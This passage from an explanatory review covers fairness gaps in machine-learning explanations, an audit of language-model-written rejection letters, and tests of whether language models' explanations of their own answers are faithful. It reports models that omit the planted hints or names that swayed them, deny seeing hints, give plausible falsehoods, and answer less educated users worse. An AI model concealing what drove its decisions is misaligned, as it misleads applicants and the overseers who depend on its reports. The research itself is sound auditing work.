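They trained a neural network and a logistic regression (a simple model based on a weighted sum) on each of four datasets. One of their explainers was LIME, a popular method that fits a weighted sum to the model's behaviour around a single case. LIME's gaps, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Prediction | Groups | Neural network: gap from average | Neural network: gap among groups | Logistic regression: gap from average | Logistic regression: gap among groups |
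|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Men, women | 6.9 | 20.6 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Passing the bar exam | Five racial groups | 21.4 | 12.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Death in intensive care | Men, women | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending | Two racial groups | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The study's headline finding is that fidelity is up to 21% lower for disadvantaged groups. That figure comes from the neural network that predicted bar exam results. In six of the eight combinations, fidelity for the worst-served group was at most 2 points below average. Large gaps therefore occur with ordinary methods and data, but they are not typical.

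It is also hard to predict which group will be worse served. In the income data, it was men. We can infer this because the worse-served sex was 6.9 points below average, a third of the 20.6-point gap between the sexes, which is only possible if that sex makes up about two-thirds of the data, as men do.

SHAP had no fidelity gap when it could use every input, because its contributions add up to the model's score by construction. The sum therefore reproduces the decision whether or not the individual contributions are informative. When Balagopalan and colleagues restricted the explanations to fewer inputs, gaps appeared for SHAP and grew for LIME. That restriction is realistic, since a letter to an applicant usually gives only a few main reasons.

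Fidelity gaps also affect whether an explanation can reveal an unfair model. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that the difference in approval rates between two groups under the substitute differs from the model's by exactly the difference between the groups' average errors. In the earlier example of an understated gap, the substitute's approval rate was 1 point too low for men and 1 point too high for women, so it showed a gap of 18 points instead of 20. Even frequent errors don't distort this comparison if they shift both groups' approval rates equally.

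### Which methods and data produce gaps

Unequal explanations could do harm even if a model made errors equally often in every group. In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) imagine a diagnostic model that wrongly relies on the name of the hospital. Doctors can see this in the explanations for male patients, so they distrust the model and use their own judgement. For female patients, the explanations list fever and heart rate instead, so doctors trust the model and accept its mistakes.

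They tested six attribution methods on credit, school and reoffending data, with a linear model and a neural network for each dataset. Besides fidelity, they measured stability (whether similar people get similar explanations), consistency (whether repeated runs on one person agree) and sparsity (how many inputs count as important). Scores differed significantly between groups in 30 of the 162 combinations of method, model, dataset and measure (18.5%). Significant gaps were most common for Integrated Gradients (33.3%), which adds up a neural network's sensitivity to each input along a path from a reference point, and SHAP (29.6%), compared with 11.1% for LIME. Seven of the eleven significant gaps on the main fidelity measure involved neural networks.

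SHAP can do so badly here and perfectly in the other audit because Dai and colleagues define fidelity differently. They add a little random noise to every input outside the explanation's top five and measure how much the model's score changes. A large change means the explanation left out something important. This test is closer to what a reader of a short list needs than a check that all the contributions add up.

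The 18.5% figure warrants some caution. Chance alone would produce about eight significant results in 162 tests, well below the 30 found, but the study did not correct for multiple testing. Each test compared only five runs per group, which cannot give a p-value much below 0.008, so no individual result could have remained significant after a strict correction. Some of the differences may also be legitimate, as Dai and colleagues say of sparsity, because if a model uses more inputs for one group, faithful explanations for that group will be longer.

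Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of gaps in explanation fidelity between groups in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*. They simulated 20,000 people, changed one property of the data at a time and measured the gap in LIME's fidelity between two groups. Having few examples of one group, an often suspected cause, never produced a gap of more than 1.6 points. Leaving out an input that affects the outcome had an effect of the same size. The gap reached 4.5 points when the training data covered only part of one group's range, for example if a bank had no past loans to women on low incomes. It reached 27.6 points when an input had a different relation to the outcome in each group, for example if longer hours raised income for men but not for women.

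That largest gap occurred with a neural network that did not have group membership as an input. With that input, the gap was 5.9 points. Without it, the network probably had to infer the group from other inputs, which would make its behaviour too complex for LIME's weighted sum to approximate. Deleting a protected attribute from a model can therefore make its explanations less equal. But when the training data covered only part of one group's range, deletion narrowed the gap from 4.5 points to 0.8. Contrary to the simulation, deletion also narrowed the gap slightly on real census income data, from 7.8 points to 6.7. These results do not support a general rule about deletion, and they cover only LIME.

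Attempts to close the gaps have had mixed results. Balagopalan and colleagues retrained LIME with extra weight on the cases it had got wrong, which narrowed the gaps on three of the four datasets when the model was a neural network. They also trained another explainer, a small decision tree, on equal numbers from each group, but this mostly did not help and in one case made the gap much wider. When they debiased the neural network that predicted bar exam results, the tree's gap in matching the network's decisions fell from 7.4 points to 0.8, but its gap in how well it ranked people rose from 5.8 to 7.0. An auditor who reported only one of those measures could have called the intervention a success or a failure, depending on which one.

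Little evidence yet shows how such gaps affect decisions. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer who relies on explanations, and estimated that unequal fidelity could lead to more than 200 wrong decisions among some 60,000 law school applications a year. They took the officer's error rates from experiments on a different task, and say studies with real users would need to confirm the effect.

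### Later audits of models that read text

The early audits used tables of data, in which sex is one column, but in text, gender may be evident from a pronoun, a job title or a name. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) tested six attribution methods on five small language models that classify text. Several of its measures are based on how far the model's confidence falls when the words that an explanation marks as important are deleted or masked. In 72.4% of 5,040 runs, the results differed significantly between male and female texts, and in 54.8% of runs the difference was also more than trivial.

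These rates are much higher than the 18.5% in tabular data, but more than half of the runs used a task in which the model had to identify the gender in a sentence. The sentences came in pairs such as "She takes her to a hospital" and "He takes her to a hospital". The model was therefore predicting gender itself, which models that assess loan applications rarely do. When the researchers turned reoffending records into text, the two standard faithfulness measures still differed significantly in 63% of runs.

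The paired sentences also help to separate the explainer's effect from that of biased data. Dhaini and colleagues trained two models from scratch on only these balanced pairs, so the models could not have learned stereotypes from the internet. The explanations still differed by gender in more than 80% of runs. The researchers conclude that the explanation methods contribute to the disparity, though datasets and models influence it too.

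An audit can also test whether explanations are equally plausible for different groups. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, used 20,148 social media posts in which people had marked the words that made a post hateful or offensive. They compared these marks with the words that attribution methods picked out, for posts about eight groups, including women, Jewish people and refugees. Debiasing the model's predictions alone did not remove the differences between groups in how well the two matched. Training the model to also predict the human marks, and not to encode which group a post was about, reduced these differences substantially.

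This matters to moderators who rely on highlighted words to decide borderline cases. But an explanation can match the words people marked without being faithful to the model. For example, a model's prediction might depend on a slur while its explanation highlights the whole insulting phrase that a person would have marked. The explanation would then score well on plausibility even though it misrepresents what the model used. Explanations that are equally plausible across groups could therefore convince moderators equally, even if they are more often wrong for one group.

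### Unequal cost of recourse

Recourse is a person's ability to get an unfavourable decision reversed by changing something about their situation. The change required can differ between groups even if every explanation is faithful. Suppose a lender approves anyone who earns at least $3,000 a month. The men it refuses earn $2,800 on average and the women it refuses earn $2,400. Each refused applicant gets a correct counterfactual explanation, but the average man needs to earn another $200 a month and the average woman another $600.

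Popoola and Sheppard treat the cost of recourse as one of seven dimensions of fair explanation. They criticise an earlier survey for treating the fairness of recourse as a problem of optimising costs rather than as part of fair explanation. Measuring the cost requires choosing a unit. In dollars, the woman's cost is three times the man's. As a share of current income, hers is 25% and his is about 7%, so hers is three and a half times as large. Neither figure reflects how hard it is to get a raise, which may differ between men and women.

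The lender cannot lower this cost by rewording the letter, because the cost depends on the approval rule and applicants' incomes. But the lender can widen the difference by telling women only about the $600 when a smaller loan would also have been enough.

### The first audit of narratives

A narrative adds another step at which explanations can become unequal. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) checked whether language models translated SHAP values into narratives equally well for different groups. They took the SHAP values as the truth and did not assess whether those values or the predictive model were fair.

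Their four public datasets cover loan applicants in 1970s Germany, employees of Saudi private companies, Portuguese secondary-school pupils and American law students. For each dataset, they trained a predictive model without the protected attributes and tied an adverse decision to its predictions: no loan, no promotion, compulsory remedial classes or no place at law school. The last three are hypothetical. They took 100 people with an adverse decision from each dataset and had five language models write each person a letter of up to 250 words. The prompt contained the person's data, typical values among accepted people, the predicted risk, and the three inputs with the largest SHAP values. It also stated that the predictive model had not used the protected attributes.

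They generated the letters under three conditions. The prompt disclosed the person's sex, age, race or health in the first, withheld all of these in the second, and disclosed them with one value changed in the third. For example, a woman's record in the third condition was labeled "male" but otherwise unchanged. These conditions allow five comparisons, shown here for sex.

| Comparison | Letters compared | What a difference means |
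|---|---|---|
| Total | Women's and men's, sex disclosed | The groups get different letters, for whatever reason |
| Indirect | Women's and men's, sex withheld | The rest of their data causes a difference |
| Disclosure | The same women's, sex disclosed and withheld | Disclosing sex changes the letter |
| Direct | The same women's, labelled female and male | The value of the label changes the letter |
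| Value | Women's labelled male, and actual men's | The rest of their data causes a difference even under the same label |

The direct comparison is like sending out identical CVs with different names, a classic test for discrimination in hiring. The other four are needed because a letter can be worse for women even if the language model does not react to their sex.

Van den Bulck and colleagues scored each letter on faithfulness, coverage and sentiment. Faithfulness had three parts: whether the letter stated the person's data correctly, gave the right direction for each main input (for or against the person), and put the inputs in the right order of importance. Coverage was the share of inputs that the letter mentioned, counted separately for the top three, the other inputs and the protected attributes. Sentiment was the number of positive words minus the number of negative words, divided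 by the total of both, based on a standard English word list. A separate language model extracted the facts from each letter. The researchers checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 completely correct. They also checked the extractions behind every significant disparity.

They found 59 significant disparities: 19 in faithfulness, 34 in coverage and 6 in sentiment. These totals are a poor guide to the size of the problem. One difference in how often letters mention race and gender is counted three times among the 34, once each for race, gender and the two combined. They also corrected for multiple testing separately within each of several hundred small batches of tests. Each batch had up to a 5% chance of producing a false alarm, so some of the 59 disparities are probably due to chance. The most convincing are those with very small p-values or an identifiable cause in the text of the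 letters.

### Plausible falsehoods

Faithfulness varied widely between the language models, and the two most expensive ones did best.

| Language model | Price per million output tokens | Correct data | Correct direction | Correct order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $7.50 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | $4.00 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | $0.75 | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
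| GPT-4o mini | $0.30 | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | $0.10 | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

In 86% of the errors in direction, the letter presented something that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues use the term "plausible falsehood" for a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the SHAP values. In the German loan data, for example, having no checking account and having a credit history labelled "critical" both lowered the predicted risk, but GPT-4o mini never described these inputs correctly. Anyone who knew about lending but not about this model would probably have made the same mistake.

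The clearest disparity was among the Saudi employees. One to five years of work experience counted in favour of every employee who had it, but GPT-4o mini wrote that it counted against them in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that more experience goes with stability and commitment. More of the women (53%) than the men (26%) had one to five years of experience. As a result, GPT-4o mini correctly stated whether the most important input counted for or against the employee in 37% of the women's letters and 70% of the men's. It did so in 34% of letters for employees aged 21 to 30 and 67% of letters for older ones.

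The language model made the same mistake about anyone with a short career, and more of those people were young or female. The swapped labels show that it was not reacting to the protected attribute. When the prompt described the younger employees as older, the share of correct letters fell only from 34% to 32%. In the matching comparison, 68% of letters to employees who were actually older were correct.

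This case shows a weakness in conditional invariance, the requirement that people who are alike in every relevant respect get the same range of explanations. A woman and a man who each had three years of experience got the same false statement, so the letters satisfied the requirement on this point even though they misinformed women far more often.

In the German loan data, GPT-4o mini also tended to rank the checking account first, whatever its SHAP value. The checking account was actually the most important input for 57% of the men but only 38% of the women, so the letters gave the right main reason for 90% of men and 65% of women.

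Other falsehoods arose when the language model had to justify a decision that the information it was given did not support. For a third of the pupils, all three main inputs pointed towards passing. They were still assigned remedial classes because the study set the threshold at a 10% predicted risk of failure. Ministral 14B and Mistral Large presented strengths as risks, and told pupils who had never failed a class about their past difficulties. An honest letter would have said that little in the prediction counted against the pupil and that the threshold was low. All three inputs pointed towards passing for 44% of pupils in poor health, against 25% of other pupils. Even when the prompt left out health, Mistral Large gave the right direction for an input's effect 83% of the time for pupils in poor health and 92% of the time for others. For Ministral 14B, the figures were 56% and 75%.

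GPT-4o mini sometimes changed the facts. It wrote that Saudi employees who had job offers from other companies had received few offers, and suggested that this might reflect a lack of confidence. In effect, it replaced the employee's answer with the most common answer among accepted employees and then added a reason for it.

None of the 19 faithfulness disparities occurred with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1. The largest gaps occurred with GPT-4o mini, an old and cheap model whose tested version dates from July 2024. Plausible falsehoods should become rarer as organisations move to better models, but an organisation that still uses an old model for routine letters will continue to get the same errors.

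### What a disclosed attribute changes

Better models still had the problem of coverage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most faithful on direction and order, but it accounted for 17 of the 34 disparities. In some letters to rejected law school applicants, it added a disclaimer that gender and race had played no role in the decision. It did this for 12% of white applicants, 38% of non-white applicants and 60% of Hispanic applicants. When the non-white applicants were relabelled as white in the prompt, their rate fell to 10%, so the racial label itself was responsible.

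Letters were limited to 250 words, so a disclaimer left less room for other content. Letters with a disclaimer mentioned 10.7% of the inputs outside the top three, compared with 23.6% for letters without one. Letters to non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of those inputs when the prompt disclosed race and 28.0% when it did not. But the law school data had only three such inputs, so the average loss was less than half an input per letter. This loss is small, though the omitted information might have shown an applicant what to improve.

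The disclaimer may also reassure applicants more than it should. It was accurate in that the predictive model never received race as an input, but the model could still have relied on proxies for race. An applicant who reads that race played no role is unlikely to consider that possibility.

Health had a more harmful effect. GPT-4o mini mentioned it in 27.9% of letters to pupils in poor health and 1.8% of letters to pupils in good health. Nearly half of these mentions presented health as a factor in the outcome, although the prompt said the predictive model had not used it. Such a letter would have misled a pupil into thinking that illness was part of the reason for the remedial classes. When the researchers relabelled healthy pupils as unwell, the share of letters that mentioned health rose from 2% to 44%.

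Some differences in coverage seem harmless. The language models mentioned an applicant's undergraduate grade average in 45% of letters when it was above the average of accepted applicants and in 25% when it was below, and women more often had high averages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned grades in 54% of letters to women but in only 13% of letters to men labelled as women, so it was responding to the grades and not to the label. Van den Bulck and colleagues suggest that differences caused by a person's own data can be legitimate personalisation, while differences caused by the label alone generally are not. Such personalisation is legitimate only if the letter is true, however, because plausible falsehoods also come from people's own data.

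The evidence on tone is weaker. GPT-4.1 wrote slightly less positive letters to boys than to girls, with scores of 0.37 and 0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1. The difference disappeared when the prompt left out the pupil's sex, and relabelling girls as boys lowered their score to 0.36. This is good evidence that the label caused the difference. Mistral Large wrote less positively to younger pupils when the prompt gave their age, at 0.29 against 0.42. These differences amount to about one word per letter, because in a letter with 20 words from the list, turning one negative word into a positive one raises the score by 0.1. The list was also designed for product reviews. It counts "risk" as negative even when a letter is only naming what the model predicted, and it cannot distinguish warm wording from condescension.

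### Why one remedy is not enough

The audit suggests two remedies for different disparities. Using a more faithful language model removes most plausible falsehoods, and so also the groups' unequal exposure to them, but the disclaimers and differences in tone remain. Withholding protected attributes mostly removes the disclaimers and tone differences, because the language model no longer receives the labels that trigger them, but it doesn't prevent false statements that come from work experience or bank balances.

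Withholding protected attributes from the prompt can even make explanations less accurate. Without them, GPT-4o mini replaced employees' answers about outside job offers in 20 of 38 cases, up from 6. For women, the share of data it stated correctly fell from 95.6% to 84.2%. Van den Bulck and colleagues do not explain why. Ministral 14B showed the opposite pattern for young employees, getting the direction of inputs right less often when the prompt disclosed the attributes (69% against 81%). An organisation with a weaker model would have to test prompts with and without the attributes on its own letters.

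Only the combination of using the two most faithful models and withholding the attributes left no significant disparity between groups. However, most comparisons had only around 50 people on each side, so a difference as large as 42 of 50 men and 35 of 50 women receiving a correct letter would not have been significant. The study also used a single prompt template, one letter per case and condition, English text and broad categories such as white and non-white, so the result may not hold for other letters or for smaller groups.

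The combination also has drawbacks. Van den Bulck and colleagues worry that fairness becomes something an institution can buy, although at the listed prices a letter from the most expensive model costs about a cent or less, which is trivial beside the value of a loan. Privacy seems a more serious obstacle, because a bank that wants to keep applicants' data on its own computers needs a model it can run there, and the small model best suited to that was among the least faithful. Withholding attributes also rules out letters that depend on them, such as an explanation of a medical decision in which age matters.

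No applicants, employees or pupils read these letters, so the audit does not show whether people who receive a false reason appeal less often or waste effort on the wrong change. The audit compared each letter with the SHAP values, so a letter that repeats them accurately scores 100% for faithfulness even if they are wrong about why the model refused a woman.

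## Audits of language models that explain their own answers

In the audit of narratives, every letter could be checked against the list of SHAP values it started from. Even software can catch some errors this way. In *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), a reviewing model rejected a text for a patient because it gave hypertension and gender as reasons for a predicted stroke, when both had lowered the score.

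When a language model explains its own decision, auditors have no list of the factors it used, and nobody can yet extract one from the model's internal computation. Auditors therefore change one thing in the input, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the stated reasons mention what they changed.

### One résumé under two names

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, print one such test in full. They asked Claude 4 Sonnet to screen candidates for an IT job at Meta, with more than 200 applicants for 20 interview slots, and warned it not to discriminate. They submitted the same résumé twice, once under the name Tamika Williams (she/her) and once under Todd Baker (he/him), with matching email addresses. The model recommended an interview for Williams and rejected Baker.

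| Point in the résumé | Explanation for Williams (interview) | Explanation for Baker (reject) |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 years in IT | "well beyond mid-level" | "solid experience" |
| Military and government career | A concern, but the core skills are transferable | A reason he might not be in the top tier |
| Layout | Worth an interview "despite some format issues" | "outdated resume format" counts against him |

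Neither explanation mentions race or gender, and a recruiter who read only one would find nothing odd in it. But both decisions were based on the same career, so the explanations cannot both be complete.

One pair proves little, though. This one changes both race and gender, and a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it might have decided differently on a second run even under the same name. Auditors therefore run many résumés and count the reversals in each direction. Suppose a model reverses its decision on 85 of 1,000 résumés when the name changes, 60 in favour of Williams and 25 in favour of Baker. Chance should produce about as many reversals each way, so the excess of 35 is the effect of the name, a gap of 3.5 percentage points in interview rates. Up to 50 of the 85 reversals may have had nothing to do with the name, and explanations that omit it could be correct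 in those cases. A model whose explanations were perfectly faithful would therefore not score 100% on this test.

### Planted hints

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) made this kind of test well known. The researchers planted cues in test questions, for instance by arranging the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct option was always (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the cue to a wrong answer and wrote step-by-step reasoning for that answer without mentioning the cue. The study also tested for social stereotypes with questions that described two people from different groups and gave too little information to tell which of them had, say, done something wrong. The researchers added a weak clue about each person and then swapped the clues between them. A model that relied on the clues should have changed its answer. Sometimes the models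 named the stereotyped person both times and justified the choice with whichever clue fit.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied the method to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

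Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. One hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, and another was a claim that the model had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of its cases, almost double the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to blunter hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

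The measured rate of acknowledgement depends heavily on how acknowledgement is defined. For the professor hint, Young's main judge counted an acknowledgement only if the reasoning depended on the hint, and found one in 53.9% of cases. A second procedure accepted any matching phrase, such as "the professor believes", and found one in 97.3% of the same texts. So nearly all the texts mentioned the professor, but only about half presented the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer.

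Most of that text is the model's reasoning, which a user may never open, so Young also searched for keywords in the reasoning and the final answer separately.

| Model | Hint mentioned in the working | Hint mentioned in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
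| Average of all 12 | 87.5% | 28.6% |

Young's conclusion that the models suppress the acknowledgement in their answers seems too strong. The prompt told them to select one option and did not ask for reasons, and a reply of just "B" counts as a failure to acknowledge the hint. The table does show how little a person learns from the answer alone.

### Hiring, loans and admissions

Exam questions with planted hints are artificial, so the hiring results matter more. With bare prompts, the models that Karvonen and Marks tested showed little racial or gender bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black over White candidates and women over men. They searched the models' justifications for keywords and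 had GPT-4o review them, and found none that mentioned race or gender. Claude 4 Sonnet favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points in one setting. The researchers examined the 63 résumés on which its decision had flipped and again found no mention of either. Random reversals cannot explain that absence when the gap is so large.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for biases that models leave out of their reasoning. One language model proposed attributes that might matter and wrote two versions of each application, and seven others decided on them. The researchers used the same collection of résumés, along with synthetic loan and university applications. They called a bias unverbalised if it was statistically significant and the model cited the attribute in its reasoning in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision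 changed between versions. In hiring, they found unverbalised gender biases in five of the seven models, all favouring women and mostly of 3 to 5 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often when one added sentence gave the applicant a minority religion, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the changed decisions. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable for one version of the applicant and acceptable for the other. A third of the reported effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, so the overall pattern is more trustworthy than any single result.

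Grok 4.1 Fast was the exception. It mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, often by guessing at a candidate's background from the name. But in loan decisions it typically called such details irrelevant, and the method counts a dismissal as a mention. A model could therefore pass by denying that an attribute influenced its answer when it did, much as the disclaimers in the law school letters might reassure applicants too much.

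The direction of bias varies. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five mostly older models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. Estimates for the male versions were 1% to 2.8% higher on average. Part of the gap came from adjectives the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. With the adjectives held equal, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models when the prompt described an ordinary recruiter, and in one of four when it described a senior expert. The models also wrote short recommendations. For women, these used warmer words and fewer words about assertiveness. Those differences mostly reflected the added adjectives, and the name line alone rarely made a significant difference.

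### What an omitted reason shows

A model might leave a reason out of its explanation to keep it short, because the model cannot report the reason, or because its training or instructions discourage admitting it. Researchers disagree about how much each factor contributes.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any short text must leave out most of what happens in a large network. They had models answer the same hinted question many times and estimated the chance that at least one of 16 explanations would mention the hint. For the professor hint, that chance was close to 90% for one small model and below 50% for two others. For hints hidden in metadata or in visual markers, extra attempts barely raised the chance for these models.

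Brevity thus explains some omissions, but the 90% figure makes the models look better than they are. If each explanation had only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would already be 89%, but an applicant gets only one letter. Brevity also does not explain the Williams and Baker case. Some of Karvonen and Marks's prompts asked for only one or two sentences of reasoning, but in this case Claude 4 Sonnet wrote long lists of strengths and concerns, and even mentioned the layout of the résumé.

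A better defence of the short explanation is that a small influence can tip a borderline decision, and an honest summary of the main factors might leave it out. Whether that omission is acceptable depends on the question. "Why did you reject Baker?" has several true answers, but "Why Williams and not Baker?" has only one possible answer, which is the one thing that differed between them. Miller's survey found that people usually want an answer to the second kind of question.

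Zaman and Srivastava also found that reasoning which never mentions a hint can still carry its effect. When they took reasoning that a model had written under the influence of a hint and gave it back to the model with the hint removed from the question, the hinted answer became more likely. The hint had therefore changed which arguments the model wrote, and those arguments then changed the answer rather than merely justifying it afterwards. A recruiter in a similar position would be reading arguments that affected the decision, with no sign of why the model had chosen them.

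The evidence on self-knowledge is more favourable to the models than the hint tests suggest. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They measure

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Across 18 models and seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, the models' explanations reduced observers' errors in predicting the models' decisions by 11% to 37%. A 30% reduction, for example, would raise the observers' accuracy from 80% to 86%. The observers were other language models, so the figures do not measure how much a person would learn.

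Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Models' explanations therefore seem to contain some information about their own decisions that other models' explanations lack, but another capable model could have guessed most of what they convey.

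Psychologists have found something similar in people. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason, and almost all denied that position had affected their choice when asked about it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour using general theories about why people do such things, so their explanations are no more accurate than those of an observer who shares those theories. A model trained on human writing can draw on many such theories, including ones about what usually makes a candidate worth interviewing.

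Some results look more like concealment. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes tests in which reasoning models used hints but denied seeing any. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five observers into predicting the next decision wrongly.

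In the income data, however, changes in sex, race or age were no more likely than other changes to come with a misleading explanation, while changes in education and occupation were more likely to. If the explanations concealed social bias, they should have been misleading most often about sex and race. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mainly have trouble putting complicated criteria into words. This result may not carry over to hiring. The prompts that Karvonen and Marks used warned against discrimination, so a model that cited race would have revealed that it broke its instructions. Removing that warning and checking whether race then appears in the explanations would help to show whether the explanations conceal bias or the models cannot easily describe their criteria.

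When Karvonen and Marks neutralised the models' internal signals associated with race and gender, the gaps in interview rates shrank to less than 2.5 points. This shows that the information was in the models and affected their decisions, but not that the models could report it. The position of the stockings was also in the shoppers' heads, and they could not report it.

An auditor can show a model the same résumé again under another name, but a human recruiter would remember it. Researchers who study employers therefore have to send matched applications to many firms and compare averages. Keita and colleagues cite one experiment with more than 83,000 applications, in which distinctively Black names lowered the rate of replies by 2.1 percentage points. Researchers can learn little about any one rejection from such averages, whereas an auditor can run a model repeatedly to see how much a name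 mattered for a particular applicant.

### Readers who get worse answers

A model's answers may also vary with the person asking, not only with the person being judged. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara tested this in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024). They put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, and varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B all gave less accurate and less truthful answers to users described as less educated, less fluent in English or from outside the United States. Some responses were condescending or mocked the user's way of speaking.

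Few people describe themselves to a model, but their writing reveals a good deal about them. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) distinguishes identity that a user states from identity that a dialect implies. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) made 190,911 versions of real requests for writing help, at different levels of fluency, and gave them to 34 open-weight models. The models did not copy spelling mistakes, but they did mirror weaker vocabulary and organisation, and the least fluent requests got substantially worse responses than the most fluent ones. People who write in a language other than English may get even worse responses. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites higher error rates in Swahili and Burmese for models trained mostly on English.

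These studies measured the quality of answers. Their results make unequal explanations likely, since a model that gets more facts wrong for a reader will probably get more reasons wrong too, but the studies did not test this. A direct test would keep the decision fixed, change only the description of the reader, and check whether each version of the explanation predicts the model's behaviour equally well. It would also have to distinguish lower accuracy from simpler wording, which may be just what a less fluent reader needs.

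Arcuschin and colleagues found that three of their seven models approved loan applications that showed good English 2 to 5 points more often, mostly without citing language as a reason. Two of the three also favoured a formal tone. An applicant with weak English could be refused a loan partly for that reason and receive an explanation that lists only debt and income.

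## Experiments with explanations given in good faith

To find out how explanations affect people's judgement, researchers give participants decisions with known answers and vary the help they get. In the experiments described here, each explanation supports the AI's recommendation, as an honest explanation would, whether or not the recommendation is right.

### Three groups, and more than one measure

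In the standard design, one group decides alone, a second sees the AI's recommendation, and a third sees the recommendation with an explanation. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) used this design with real datasets. The AI's recommendations tended to make people more accurate, but there was no conclusive evidence that explanations improved accuracy further. Without the second group, the improvement from the recommendations would have looked like an effect of the explanations.

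Accuracy alone can hide what an explanation does. For yes-or-no decisions,

accuracy = a × c + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

where a is the share of the AI's recommendations that are right, c is the share of right recommendations that people follow, and w is the share of wrong ones that they follow. Overreliance is w, and underreliance is 1 − c. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time, and explanations raise c by 3 percentage points and w by 7. The gain is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points and the loss is 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 points, so accuracy stays the same even though people now accept more of the AI's mistakes. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the same change in behaviour would raise accuracy by 2.5 points.

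When the AI is much better than people at a task, people can improve their results by following it blindly, so a higher score is poor evidence that they used the explanation. Some researchers therefore choose tasks that people and the AI do about equally well.

Participants' own ratings cannot replace these measures. In an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered eight difficult two-choice factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An AI suggested the wrong answer half the time. A language model wrote explanations for both the right and the wrong answers, and the researchers varied whether participants saw an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

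| Help with Theta's answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Average accuracy | Rating of the justification (1–7), right answers | Rating of the justification (1–7), wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 4.45 | 3.90 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 5.99 | 5.44 |

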